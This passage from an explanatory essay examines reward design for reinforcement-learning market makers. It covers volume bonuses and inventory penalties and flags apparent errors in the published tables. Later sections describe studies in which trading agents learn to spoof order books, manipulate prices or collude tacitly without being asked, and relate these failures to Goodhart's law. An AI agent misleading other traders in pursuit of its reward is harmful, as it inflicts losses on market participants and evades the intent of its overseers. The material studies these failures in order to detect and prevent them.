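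These results describe an ideal investor and depend on the model. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options*, allowed prices to jump and found that the investor then buys fuller protection, which eases the problem. Researchers also disagree about the effect on the whole market. Basak and Shapiro concluded that investors with value-at-risk limits make falling markets more volatile, and suggested that this could help explain the large losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, extended the model and found that such investors tend to reduce volatility, though with undesirable effects in some cases.

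Unlike a value-at-risk limit, a fixed inventory threshold does not tighten when prices become more volatile. Higher volatility raises the value-at-risk of a given position, so a manager at the limit has to sell. An agent with a threshold of 100 units can keep holding 100 units without penalty. If the standard deviation in the earlier example rises from €2 to €4, the risk cost of a full band rises from €20 to €80 per step, but the agent's reward still does not include that cost.

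## An agent trained with and without each term

In theory, a volume bonus makes an agent quote too narrowly, and an inventory threshold lets it carry risk without reducing its reward. Niu and colleagues ran what appears to be the only published experiment that adds and removes both terms. They trained versions of their market maker on profit alone, profit plus each term separately, and profit plus both terms, then compared the results on fuel oil futures.

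The training data covered 126 trading days from July 2021 to March 2022, with a fifth held back for choosing settings. The test data covered 60 days from April to July 2022. Each episode again had 10,800 steps. At every step the agent could spread 20 units over two prices on each side of the book.

| Reward | Profit per episode (thousands) | Average inventory (units) | Fills (normalised) | Profit per unit of inventory |
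|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 58.8 ± 94.4 | 2,156 ± 655 | 4.43 ± 0.94 | 31 ± 48 |
| With the bonus | 42.9 ± 123.0 | 2,041 ± 465 | 4.85 ± 1.09 | 27 ± 68 |
| With the threshold penalty | 73.1 ± 53.8 | 756 ± 289 | 4.42 ± 0.96 | 90 ± 46 |
| With both | 28.1 ± 10.3 | 103 ± 15 | 5.15 ± 1.19 | 274 ± 89 |

The figures after the ± signs appear to be standard deviations across test episodes. Profit excludes the bonus, so it is comparable across all four agents. Inventory is the average size of the position, long or short, over the steps when the agent held one.

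The row for the agent trained with only the penalty may be a copying error. After rounding, its profit, inventory and both ± figures are ten times those Niu and colleagues report on fuel oil for a rival method that quotes one price on each side, yet its profit per unit of inventory, 90 ± 46, is identical. It is unclear which row is wrong. If the smaller figures belonged to this agent, adding the bonus to the penalty would have raised average profit and inventory instead of lowering them, so any comparison with the penalty-only agent is provisional.

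Niu and colleagues read the table as a success, which it is for a cautious firm. In the printed figures, the agent with both terms had by far the smallest positions and the steadiest profit. If the results follow a bell curve, it would lose money in about one episode in 300, compared with one in four for the agent trained on profit alone. It also had the most fills, so it would collect the most rebates. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that it had the lowest average profit of the four agents.

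If the penalty-only row is right, the threshold penalty alone reduced inventory by about two thirds without reducing the number of fills, which is much of what its designers hoped for. Penalties that start at the first unit of inventory can reduce trading. In *JaxMARL-HFT* (2025), agents trained on Amazon share data mostly chose not to trade, and a quadratic inventory penalty made them trade even less. The penalty still improved their results, because they lost money overall and trading less limited the losses. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but they are consistent with the argument that a penalty-free band keeps an agent trading.

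### What the bonus changed

Without the penalty, adding the bonus raised fills by about 9% and lowered average profit by 27%. The drop in profit could easily be due to chance. It was only 16,000, and if each average comes from 60 episodes, one per test day, the standard error of the difference (its typical error from chance) is about 20,000. The evidence for the increase in fills is stronger, at a little over two standard errors.

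Those calculations account for chance variation in the test days but not in training. The same design can produce very different agents from different random seeds, as happened in *JaxMARL-HFT*. Niu and colleagues do not say in the main text how many times they trained each agent. If they trained each one only once, the seed could easily have caused a 9% difference in fills.

With the penalty already in place, the changes in the printed figures are much larger. Fills rose by 17%, average profit fell by 62%, and inventory fell by 86%. On the same assumptions, the fall in profit is about six standard errors, so the choice of test days is unlikely to explain it, though a copying error could.

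Narrower quotes are unlikely to explain the missing profit either. In the quoting model used earlier, a bonus large enough to raise fills by 17% costs the firm a little over 1% of its profit. If the figures are right, most of the shortfall probably came from holding smaller positions. The agent with only the penalty held seven times as much inventory on average, and its state included price forecasts that it could use to profit from trends.

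### What would justify the lost profit

If the penalty-only row is correct and the normalised count means fills per step, the agent trained with only the penalty made about 47,700 fills per episode, and the agent trained with both terms made about 55,600. The agent with both terms earned 45,000 less, a loss of 5.7 units of profit for each extra fill.

The exchange would have to pay a rebate of 5.7 per fill to make up the difference, nearly four times the 1.5 that the penalty-only agent earned per fill on average. The trader that Menkveld studied received a rebate of about a third of its profit per trade. A rebate of that relative size would recover less than a tenth of the lost profit.

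Trading fees would make the comparison worse for the agent with both terms. The printed profit formula has no fees, and that agent earned only about 0.5 per fill. A fee of 0.5 per fill would wipe out its profit but take only a third of the penalty-only agent's. Whether the extra trading was over-trading therefore depends on the firm's actual fees and rebates, which the experiment does not include.

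The lower risk could be worth the money to some firms. The earlier objective subtracts a multiple of the variance from expected profit. Under it, a firm would be indifferent between the two agents if it valued the penalty-only agent's episodes at about 26,000 each, even though they average 73,000. A small firm that one bad morning could ruin might accept that discount for risk. A firm that runs the agent every day probably should not, because good and bad episodes largely average out.

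A larger firm could instead try to run the steadier agent at 2.6 times the size. If its results scaled proportionally, it would match the penalty-only agent's average profit with half the standard deviation and about a third of the inventory. But it would need 2.6 times as many fills, and a replay of past orders cannot show whether other traders would supply them at the same prices.

### Why a bonus might reduce inventory

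Adding the bonus made little difference to inventory when there was no penalty, but with the penalty in place it cut average inventory from 756 units to 103, if the 756 figure is right. This may be because the penalty makes a large position an obstacle to earning bonuses, but that is conjecture.

Suppose the cutoff is 100 units. An agent with no inventory earns a bonus whether it buys or sells. An agent holding 100 units incurs a penalty on the whole position if it buys one more, so it has reason to stop buying and earn bonuses only from sales. If buyers and sellers arrive equally often, waiting at the cutoff for a price rise halves its bonus income. Without the penalty, the agent can keep earning bonuses on both sides however much it holds.

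The bonus may also have made learning easier. Lejmi points out that changes in inventory value add so much noise to a profit reward that they can hide whether the agent quoted well. A bonus arrives with every fill and depends much less on where the price goes next. An agent that learned mainly from this steadier signal might rely less on large bets. That would not explain why the bonus had so little effect on inventory without the penalty, unless the noise from positions of 2,000 units obscured the bonus.

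The low inventory seems to come mainly from the reward rather than from imitating the rule-based teacher. The teacher averaged 52 units on fuel oil, but the agent trained on profit alone held over 2,000. Niu and colleagues describe changing only that agent's reward, so it presumably still imitated the teacher. An agent they trained on the full reward without imitation averaged 85 units, fewer than the full-reward agent that had the teacher.

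### How the settings were chosen

Apart from a copying error, the simplest other explanation is that the two agents had different penalties. For each reward, Niu and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest ratio of profit to inventory on the validation data. The agent with both terms may therefore have had a lower cutoff or a heavier penalty than the agent with the penalty alone. Because the table compares the best-tuned version of each reward, it does not isolate the effect of adding a bonus to a fixed penalty.

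This method of tuning also favours the full reward. The other three rewards are special cases of it, with the bonus, the penalty or both set to zero, so a thorough search should never find a worse ratio for the full reward than for the others on the validation data. The ratio also favours small positions. An agent that earns 10,000 while holding 20 units scores higher than one that earns 70,000 while holding 200, even if the firm would prefer the second.

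The tuning would be some evidence for the bonus if the penalty-only row were reliable. If a stricter penalty alone could produce a ratio near 274, a good search should have found it, but the printed ratio for the penalty-only agent is only 90. The strength of this evidence depends on how many settings Niu and colleagues tried.

The main text gives no values for the bonus rate $\beta$, the penalty $\eta$ or the cutoff $C$. Readers need $\beta$ to compare the bonus with a real rebate, and $C$ to tell whether the agent behaved as the threshold model predicts. An average inventory of 103 would fit the model well if the cutoff were 100, because the agent would be spending much of its time near the edge of the free band. If the cutoff were 500, the same average would mean that the agent stayed well inside the band. No experiment varies the bonus size, so the results cannot show whether a larger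 bonus would have caused more trading or greater losses.

Fuel oil was also the agent's best market. The agent with the full reward lost an average of 4,900 per episode on copper and 14,500 on silver. Niu and colleagues published the reward comparison only for fuel oil, and the bonus might have a different effect in a market where the average fill loses money.

Like the doubtful row in the reward comparison, some of their other results contain what look like copying errors. The silver entry for profit per unit of inventory is −274 ± 89, which is the fuel oil figure with a minus sign, but dividing the loss by the inventory beside it gives about −142. The fuel oil figures for an agent trained only by imitation are identical to a rival method's steel figures. Only the raw data could show which figures are right.

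### The printed profit formula

Niu and colleagues print the profit for each step as

$$\text{PnL}_t=\Bigl(\sum_{i} p_i^a v_i^a-\sum_{j} p_j^b v_j^b\Bigr)+(p_{t+1}-p_t)\,z_{t+1}.$$

Taken literally, this would reward endless selling, because it counts the whole price of a sale as profit. Suppose a unit trades at 4,000 yuan, roughly the price of a tonne of fuel oil during the test period. Selling one unit short would immediately add 4,000 to the reward, and the agent would lose reward on the position only if the price later rose. The agent would have no reason to buy the unit back, since that would subtract about 4,000 from the reward.

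For an episode that starts with no inventory and ends with inventory $z_T$ at price $p_T$, the printed formula adds up to

$$\text{true profit}\;-\;z_T\,p_T\;+\;\sum_t z_{t+1}(p_{t+1}-p_t).$$

An agent that finished 1,000 units short would get about 4 million from the middle term alone.

The published results are far too small to have come from the printed formula. The agent trained on profit alone held over 2,000 units on average, but the standard deviation of its profit was only 94,000, about the price of 24 units. Unless it closed its position almost exactly by the end of every episode, the formula would have given results in the millions. The behaviour of the agent trained with both terms does not fit the formula either. Its inventory fluctuated around zero on the example day, whereas an agent rewarded with the full price of every sale would have stayed short, at least up to the cutoff.

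The 2024 conference version by Niu and colleagues keeps the formula and the four sets of results. *Toward Automatic Market Making* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, presents a renamed agent. Its abstract describes a new reward for making money without holding a large inventory and does not mention a payment for volume.

A misprint remains the best explanation. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, by Spooner, Fearnley and colleagues, measures the gain on each trade from the mid-price. Niu and colleagues used its method as a baseline, so they had a correct formula to work from. It is still unclear whether their training code used the same formula as the evaluation. If it used the printed one, the huge positions of the agent trained on profit alone could come from a bug instead of trend-following. The average inventory figures cannot rule this out because they ignore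 whether a position is long or short. Publishing the average of the signed positions would help, since an agent that sells and never buys back would be short nearly all the time.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would change only the bonus and hold the penalty and cutoff fixed. The bonus could be set to 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the agent's average profit per fill without a bonus. If the agent starts near the most profitable quotes, the quoting model predicts that small bonuses will reduce total profit slightly, a bonus of half the profit per fill will reduce it by about 18%, and a bonus equal to the profit per fill will eliminate it. The number of fills should keep rising as the bonus increases.

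Repeating the test with several cutoffs, and once with no penalty, would show whether inventory follows the cutoff. The threshold model predicts that an agent with a weak forecast spends much of its time exactly at the edge of the band. Average inventory alone would not show this, so the experimenters should publish how often the agent holds each position. They should also record its half-spread, its profit before and after real fees and rebates, and, if it can send market orders, how many of its fills came from them.

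The same runs would test the conjecture about inventory. If a larger bonus reduces inventory while the penalty and cutoff stay fixed, differences in tuning cannot be the reason. The effect should be strongest with a low cutoff, which the agent reaches more often, and should disappear without the penalty.

Sixty test days would not be enough for the noisier agents. With the same variability, an experiment would need around 750 episodes per agent to detect a profit difference as small as the one between the agent trained on profit alone and the agent trained on profit plus the bonus. Comparing the agents on the same days could reduce that number, because some of the variation comes from the market and affects them all. Each reward would also need several training runs, perhaps ten, to separate the effect of the bonus from that of the random seed.

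An agent's behaviour can change abruptly as a reward setting varies, and testing only zero and one other value would not show where the change happens. Spooner, Fearnley and colleagues varied a setting that reduces the reward for gains on inventory but leaves losses at full weight. For HSBC shares, the agent began to hold less once the reduction reached about 5%, and at around 10% it moved from large, one-sided positions to small, balanced ones.

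Six bonuses, five cutoffs and ten seeds would take 300 training runs. Vadori and colleagues reduce the number of runs by training a single neural network that takes the agent's preferences as an input, including the weight on profit relative to market share. They draw new preferences at the start of each episode, so the network learns a range of behaviours in one run. A similar network could take the bonus and the cutoff as inputs, which would reduce the 300 runs to ten, one per seed. Since a shared network may smooth over abrupt changes, the experimenters should also train separate agents at a few values, especially near any point where the behaviour seems to shift.

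## Market manipulation that the reward did not ask for

In the cases so far, the firm that trained the agent bore the losses from mistakes in the reward. A reward that is right for the firm can still lead the agent to harm other traders, because the formula does not include their losses.

Spoofing is the best-studied example. A spoofer places orders it means to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. A large order to buy suggests the price is about to rise, so other traders hurry to buy, and the spoofer sells to them.

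### How an agent learns to spoof

In November 2023, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, worked out when a market-making agent would learn to spoof without anyone intending it. At each step their agent can place a small or a large limit order at the best price on either side, send a market order, or do nothing. Limit orders expire before the next step if they don't fill. No action is labelled as manipulation. The reward is

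$$\Delta W - \alpha q^2,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the mark-to-market profit, $q$ is the inventory after the step and $\alpha$ measures the firm's aversion to holding inventory. This is the quadratic penalty that matched a risk-averse firm's objective earlier, so the reward has neither a volume bonus nor a free band.

The agent observes its inventory and the tilt of the order book. The book is buy-heavy if more than twice as many shares wait at the best buying price as at the best selling price, and sell-heavy in the opposite case. Other traders react to this tilt. For Cisco shares, a new sell order at the best price had a 6.7% chance of filling within five seconds in a sell-heavy book, 10% in a neutral one and 17.7% in a buy-heavy one. In the model, a large buy order makes the book buy-heavy at the next step.

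Suppose the agent holds two units of Cisco and the book is sell-heavy. If it offers one unit for sale in each of the next two steps, and the book stays sell-heavy, it makes 0.13 sales on average. If it places a large buy order first and a sell order second, it averages 0.36 fills. The buy order has an 18.5% chance of filling in the sell-heavy book, and the sell order is then more likely to fill because the book has become buy-heavy. But the agent may end up holding three units. Counting only these two steps, the second plan earns more reward if $\alpha$ is below about 6% of the spread.

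In the model, at most one unit of a large order can fill, so a large order's only advantage over a small one is its effect on other traders.

Cartea and colleagues proved that, if fill rates depend on the tilt in this way, the optimal policy spoofs for some range of $\alpha$. A very averse agent just sells, because an accidental purchase would cost it too much. More tolerant agents generally spoof more often, either to get rid of inventory or to make a quick round trip, in which case they gain if the large order fills.

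Narrower spreads make spoofing less attractive because each fill earns less and reducing inventory with a market order costs less. The optimal policy in this model depends only on the ratio of $\alpha$ to the spread, so halving the spread halves both ends of the range.

Under this model, both reward terms studied earlier would probably encourage spoofing too, though nobody seems to have tested this. Inside a threshold's free band, if fill rates are the same on both sides, an agent does best by placing large orders on alternate sides, so that the book is tilted in favour of each order. A volume bonus on waiting orders makes each fill worth more, as a wider spread does, so it should make spoofing worthwhile for more cautious agents too.

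### The test on Nasdaq stocks

Cartea and colleagues checked their conditions on April 2023 data for Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla, with time steps of five seconds, one second and half a second. They estimated fill rates by adding hypothetical orders to the back of the historical queues. The main conditions held in all 18 combinations of stock and time step. The test shows that there was an opportunity to spoof in the market, but no agent traded on Nasdaq.

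The model's assumptions make spoofing look easier than it probably is. A real large order might fill completely and leave the agent with a position many times bigger than intended. Other traders may also fail to follow the large order. For most of the stocks, the conditions for spoofing still hold if the order fails to tilt the book up to 20% to 50% of the time, but for Cisco and Intel the limit is between 4% and 20%. The traders in the model also never learn to distrust large orders.

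Cartea and colleagues then simulated two market makers, one ten times as averse to inventory as the other. They report that adding a second agent increases spoofing in some cases and reduces it in others. But their figures for agents trading alone seem to be in the wrong columns. For Amazon at one-second steps, the same lone agent, starting with four units, spoofs 14.8 times in 50 steps in one column and 18.5 times in another. If the figures are rearranged to remove this inconsistency, adding a second agent raised the combined amount of spoofing in every Amazon and Cisco case shown where each agent had trained alone.

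When the two agents continued to learn together, they mostly avoided placing large orders that cancelled each other out. With Cisco at one-second steps and each agent starting with four units, the more averse agent stopped spoofing and took advantage of the other's large orders. Their combined number of spoofs in 50 steps fell from about 27 to 13.

### Whose objective is wrong

Cartea and colleagues distinguish spoofing from the mistakes of an algorithm that fails to optimise, which vary between algorithms and may disappear with better training. Spoofing is the best policy under the reward, so better training makes it more likely.

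Whether the reward is misspecified depends on whose preferences count. If the firm cares only about profit and inventory risk, the reward ranks policies as the firm does. It is then misspecified only relative to society's objective, which includes the losses of traders the agent misleads (an externality). If the firm would refuse to spoof on principle, the reward is misspecified for the firm too.

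Leaving fines out of the reward can also make it wrong for a firm that cares only about money. Suppose spoofing earns €1,000 a day but carries a one-in-a-thousand daily chance of a €2 million fine. The expected fine is €2,000 a day, so the firm should not spoof. An agent trained in a simulator without a regulator would still learn to spoof.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Jackson Hole conference of central bankers, Brunnermeier (2026) warns that outsiders may be unable to verify an AI agent's objectives. Verifying the objective of Cartea and colleagues' agent would not help a regulator much, because its reward has two ordinary terms and neither mentions misleading anyone.

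### Training an agent not to spoof

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) let an agent discover spoofing and then tried to prevent it. The experiment used ABIDES, the simulated stock market in which Fernández Vicente and colleagues tested their adaptive threshold. The other traders were 1,000 simple agents with private valuations of the stock and ten fast traders that predicted prices from the order book. The learning agent's reward was its realised profit minus a small charge for each request it sent to the exchange.

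Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand, then trained a detector on its orders and those of honest traders. The detector is a neural network that takes an agent's last 20 order actions and produces a score $\Theta$ between 0 and 1, which is high for spoofing. On test data it missed one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and raised 36 false alarms.

The detector can be used in training in one of two ways. Reward shaping multiplies the profit from closing a position by $1-\Theta$, where $\Theta$ is the detector's score, so a $10 profit counts as $2 if the score is 0.8. Unlike potential-based shaping, this is meant to change the best policy. Action reranking leaves the reward unchanged. Before each choice, it appends each possible action separately to the agent's recent history, scores the result, and makes suspicious actions less likely.

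| Learning agent | Average detector score | Its daily profit | Daily result of the order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to cancel or to place waiting buy orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Free to spoof | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| With action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |
| With reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |

The detector cost the agent about two thirds of its profit. The gap could be larger, because these results use orders of 2,500 shares, and the agent free to spoof earned about $121,000 a day with orders of 1,500. But both guided agents avoided the unguided agent's rare but enormous losses, which probably occurred when its spoof orders filled by accident.

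The guided agents may still have misled other traders. The order-book traders lost almost 50 times as much to them as to the agent that could not spoof. Some of that loss may come from honest use of waiting orders, which the restricted agent lacked. But the guided agents may also have found deceptive sequences that the detector missed. Byrd defines spoofing as a high detector score, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

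### Pushing prices up

An agent can also manipulate prices through its trades. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a simulated market in which many small purchases move the price more than one large sale, so a trader can profit by buying gradually and then selling everything at once. Their agent learned to buy for 20 steps and sell at the last step. They relate this behavior to reward misspecification.

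This evidence is weaker than it looks because the pattern may come from the reward formula. As printed, the formula credits the agent with the value of what it buys instead of charging for it, and the simulation forces the final sale. At a volatility estimated from Microsoft shares, neither the agent nor a strategy calculated with full knowledge of the market made a statistically significant profit.

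*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), by researchers at the Wharton School and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes a simulated group of speculators that have private information and can plan ahead. They trade alongside positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when prices fall (Knowledge at Wharton, *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*, 2026). When there is enough feedback trading, the speculators learn to push the price up together and then coordinate their selling, without communicating.

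Such a scheme is hard to sustain because each speculator has an incentive to abandon it once the bubble is large, and if no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing whoever deviated. The speculators sustain it with rules triggered by the price. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) explains a simpler version from a related study of collusion. Each algorithm holds back because it has learned that trading too aggressively will move the price past a threshold, after which the others will trade aggressively too.

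In that study, the algorithms could also harm the market by failing to optimise. When prices were very noisy, they stopped using aggressive strategies after a few bad outcomes, which reduced competition and raised their profits. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity".

In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Zheng (2026) gives one agent a manipulator's reward from the start, which these experiments do not do. Zheng's design can show how manipulation affects a market, but not whether an agent would discover manipulation while pursuing profit.

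### Who is responsible

US futures law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order before it fills. This definition fits a learning agent badly because it is unclear whether an agent has intentions in the legal sense, and because some of the spoof orders in Cartea and colleagues' model are more profitable if they fill. Byrd adds that the futures regulator's guidance excludes merely reckless trading, so a firm whose agent spoofs by accident may not have broken this rule. That defence would presumably weaken if the firm noticed the pattern and kept the agent running.

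Laws against misleading the market fit this behaviour better. Cartea and colleagues argue that European market-abuse rules prohibit the behaviour in their model, and that American securities law does too, though less clearly. European rules also require firms to test their algorithms for unintended behaviour.

In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator published a non-binding briefing for national supervisors on algorithmic trading, with a section on AI (ESMA, 2026). According to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, says that a firm that outsources its trading algorithms must keep effective control of them and be able to stop them without the supplier's consent. Supervisors can enforce duties like these without proving what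 an agent intended.

In April, the Dutch regulator AFM went further, concluding in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that AI amplifies existing risks to market integrity and creates new ones. TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026) reports the AFM's warning that AI systems can contribute to manipulation without explicit coordination. Goldstein makes a similar point about collusion. Regulators have traditionally looked for evidence of communication or intent, but algorithms that coordinate through prices alone may leave no evidence of either.

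### Evidence from real markets

There seems to be no documented case of a deployed trading agent that learned to spoof by itself. The evidence comes from models and simulations. Fair Observer's *How AI-Powered Collusion in Stock Trading Could Hurt Price Formation* (2023) likewise reported no evidence from real markets at the time for the related problem of collusion.

Goldstein argues that the simulations should still be a good guide, because an AI agent, unlike a human volunteer, does not know that it is in an experiment. This answers only part of the objection, because other traders may behave differently in a real market even if the agent does not. Real traders can learn to ignore suspicious orders, and real prices may be too noisy for an agent to learn that manipulation is profitable.

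The lack of known cases is not very reassuring either. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, and public order data does not show which orders come from the same trader. Researchers with records that identified traders did find widespread spoofing on the Korea Exchange. Investigators would need similar records, along with the firm's reward function and training logs, to establish that an agent had learned to spoof by itself.

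## How the two failures relate to Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once officials use it as a means of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits that wording to Strathern in 1997 and gives the example of a campaign against rats in colonial Hanoi. The authorities paid a bounty for each rat tail, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

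A volume bonus resembles the bounty on tails because the designer wants profitable trading but rewards volume. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between a goal and its measure can break: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The bonus can fail in all four ways, but the causal variant best explains over-trading.

### Days that were busy by luck

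In the regressional variant, the measure $M$ is the goal $G$ plus noise:

$$M = G + \text{noise}.$$

Anyone who picks the highest $M$ is partly selecting for noise. For example, a firm might train 20 agents that differ only in their random seed, then keep the one with the highest proxy reward in a test week. A volume bonus adds luck to the scores, since some agents will happen to be at the front of the queue when a burst of orders arrives. If luck accounts for half the variance in the scores, and skill and luck both follow a bell curve, an agent that scored €40 a day above average will typically score only €20 a day above average in later weeks.

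This costs the firm little. The chosen agent is still better than one picked at random, and a longer test would reduce the noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, suggests that this is the easiest variant to overcome, because Bayes' theorem can be used to correct for it. The exception is long-tailed noise, in which rare errors are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail determines whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful.

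*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The objection is fair for the volume bonus, because luck makes volume a noisier measure but doesn't explain why an agent would narrow its quotes until it loses money.

### Bonuses outside the tested range

In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. This can happen when the designer has fitted a simple rule to a narrow range of data. In the quoting model used earlier, a bonus of 0.2 cents per share costs the firm about 0.5% of its profit. A bonus of 2 cents costs it the entire profit, although a designer who tested only the smaller bonus and drew a straight line would expect a loss of about 5%.

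The relationship can also change at a boundary, such as the bonus at which churning starts to pay, or the bonus at which an agent quoting in whole cents gives up a full cent. Tests below the boundary don't show what happens above it. *Embedded Agency* says this is why extremal failures often come with little or no warning.

### Fills that accompany profit without causing it

The causal variant arises when someone acts on a correlation without asking what produced it. For example, the quoting agent with no bonus has a half-spread of 5 cents and earns €200 an hour from 100 fills. On a day when twice as many customers arrive, it makes 200 fills an hour and earns €400. A firm that reviews such days will find that each extra fill came with an extra €2 of profit.

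The customers caused both the fills and the profit. If the agent instead gets its 200 fills by quoting more tightly, it has to cut its half-spread to about 3.6 cents, and its profit falls to €123.

A designer who takes the €2 as the value of a fill might add it to the agent's reward as a bonus. This bonus, 2 cents per share, is exactly enough to wipe out the firm's profit in the model. The same happens whatever numbers are chosen, because the agent earns $1/k$ per share at the best half-spread. The firm's records will therefore show $1/k$, and a bonus of $1/k$ always reduces the firm's profit to zero. More data of the same kind would not correct the designer's error and would make the designer more confident in the wrong number.

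Manheim and Garrabrant list several forms of the causal variant. Churning is closest to the one they call metric manipulation, in which someone sets the measure directly, as when a teacher changes students' grades. The trades count towards volume even though no customer wanted them.

### The selling program of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, put much of the blame on a program that used trading volume to decide how fast to sell. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, an investor used it to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program submitted orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes.

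This rule is sensible in a normal market, since heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that day there were not. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the value of buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had dropped from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion by early afternoon. High-frequency traders and others bought the contracts at first. Volume then rose, and the program responded by selling more (CNNMoney, 2010). Euromoney's *Securities trading* quotes the CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, as saying that much of the day's volume came from fast traders passing positions back and forth within seconds.

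A rule like this can feed on itself. Suppose other traders generate a volume of $B$ contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands another $h$ times within the minute. If the program counts every trade, including its own, its sales settle at

$$\frac{0.09\,B}{1-0.09\,(1+h)}$$

contracts a minute. With no resales, that is about 10% of $B$. With five resales per contract it is about 20%, although not one more buyer has arrived who wants to keep the contracts. Above about ten resales, the program's sales grow without limit. This arithmetic is only an illustration, and real traders would not pass contracts around at a constant rate.

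The seller, the fund manager Waddell & Reed, disputed that its trades were disruptive. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, it said that it believed it was one of 250 firms trading the contract during the fall, that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily, and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened for less than a second. Whoever caused the crash, the shrinking supply of buy orders suggests that volume was a poor guide to liquidity that afternoon.

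The program was not a learning agent, and nobody paid it for volume, but the crash is still evidence about volume as a measure of liquidity. Volume can rise while liquidity falls, and a trader's own orders can help produce the rise.

### Counterparties who take advantage of tight quotes

In the adversarial variant, someone with different aims breaks the link between measure and goal. In the quoting model, adverse selection costs the agent 3 cents per share whatever it quotes, but real traders choose when to trade. Someone who expects the price to rise by 4 cents would lose a cent per share by buying from an agent with a half-spread of 5 cents. If a bonus leads the agent to cut its half-spread to 3 cents, the same trader gains a cent per share.

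A bonus of 2 cents has this effect, and the firm just breaks even if adverse selection still costs 3 cents. If the tighter quotes attract better-informed traders and raise that cost to 3.5 cents, the firm loses €136 an hour. An agent trained in a simulator with a fixed cost of 3 cents would not have learned to widen its quotes when that cost rises.

Manheim and Garrabrant also include what they call cobra effects, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Once someone offers an agent an incentive, they write its goal as its original goal plus the measure. Niu and colleagues' reward also has this form, with profit as the original goal and traded value as the measure. The comparison fits the wash traders on LooksRare well, since they had their own aims before anyone offered them tokens. It fits a trained agent less well, because the designer wrote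 both parts of its goal. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* describes the adversarial category as too broad to be very useful, and the category does include both a rival trader and the firm's own software.

### The threshold leaves a quantity out

An agent with an inventory threshold can lose the firm money without inflating any measure. If the cutoff is 100 units and the agent holds 100, the reward correctly records that it has not exceeded the cutoff. The relationship between inventory and risk is also the same before and after training. The loss comes from the risk of those 100 units, which the reward leaves out.

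*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies rewards with omissions like this. In its model, the designer cares about $L$ attributes of the world, but the reward depends on only some of them. The designer's utility $U$ increases with every attribute. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which states $s$ are possible, so increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum.

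They first prove that if the optimisation settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the agent could give up a little of it to gain more of something the reward counts.

Their main theorem gives the condition under which this becomes disastrous. For every level of utility $u$, the set of states that are possible and at least that good,

$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and }\ U(s)\ge u\},$$

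must be compact, which here means that it does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Then, however low $u$ is, optimising an incomplete reward eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete reward escapes this guarantee.

To apply the theorem to inventory, let the two attributes be expected profit $P = mz$ and safety $S = -\tfrac{a}{2}s^2z^2$, where $z$ is the position, $m$ the expected price rise, $s$ the standard deviation of the price change and $a$ the firm's dislike of risk. Eliminating $z$ gives

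$$S = -\frac{a s^2}{2m^2}\,P^2.$$

Doubling the expected profit quadruples the cost of the risk, so the total $P+S$ rises to a peak and then falls without limit. In the earlier example, where the forecast is a one-cent rise, the total peaks at 2.5 units. It is back to zero at 5 units, and at 100 units the firm is €19 worse off per step than with no position.

| Premise | Does it hold for inventory under a threshold? |
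|---|---|
| The reward omits something the designer values | Yes below the cutoff, but not above it |
| More of what the reward counts eventually costs some of what it omits | Yes if the agent has a forecast. Without one, a larger position brings no expected profit |
| Extreme trade-offs are never worthwhile to the designer | Yes for a risk-averse firm |
| The agent pursues the reward all the way to its maximum | Only approximately, after thorough training |
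| The omitted quantity can become bad enough | No, as long as the agent stays below the cutoff |

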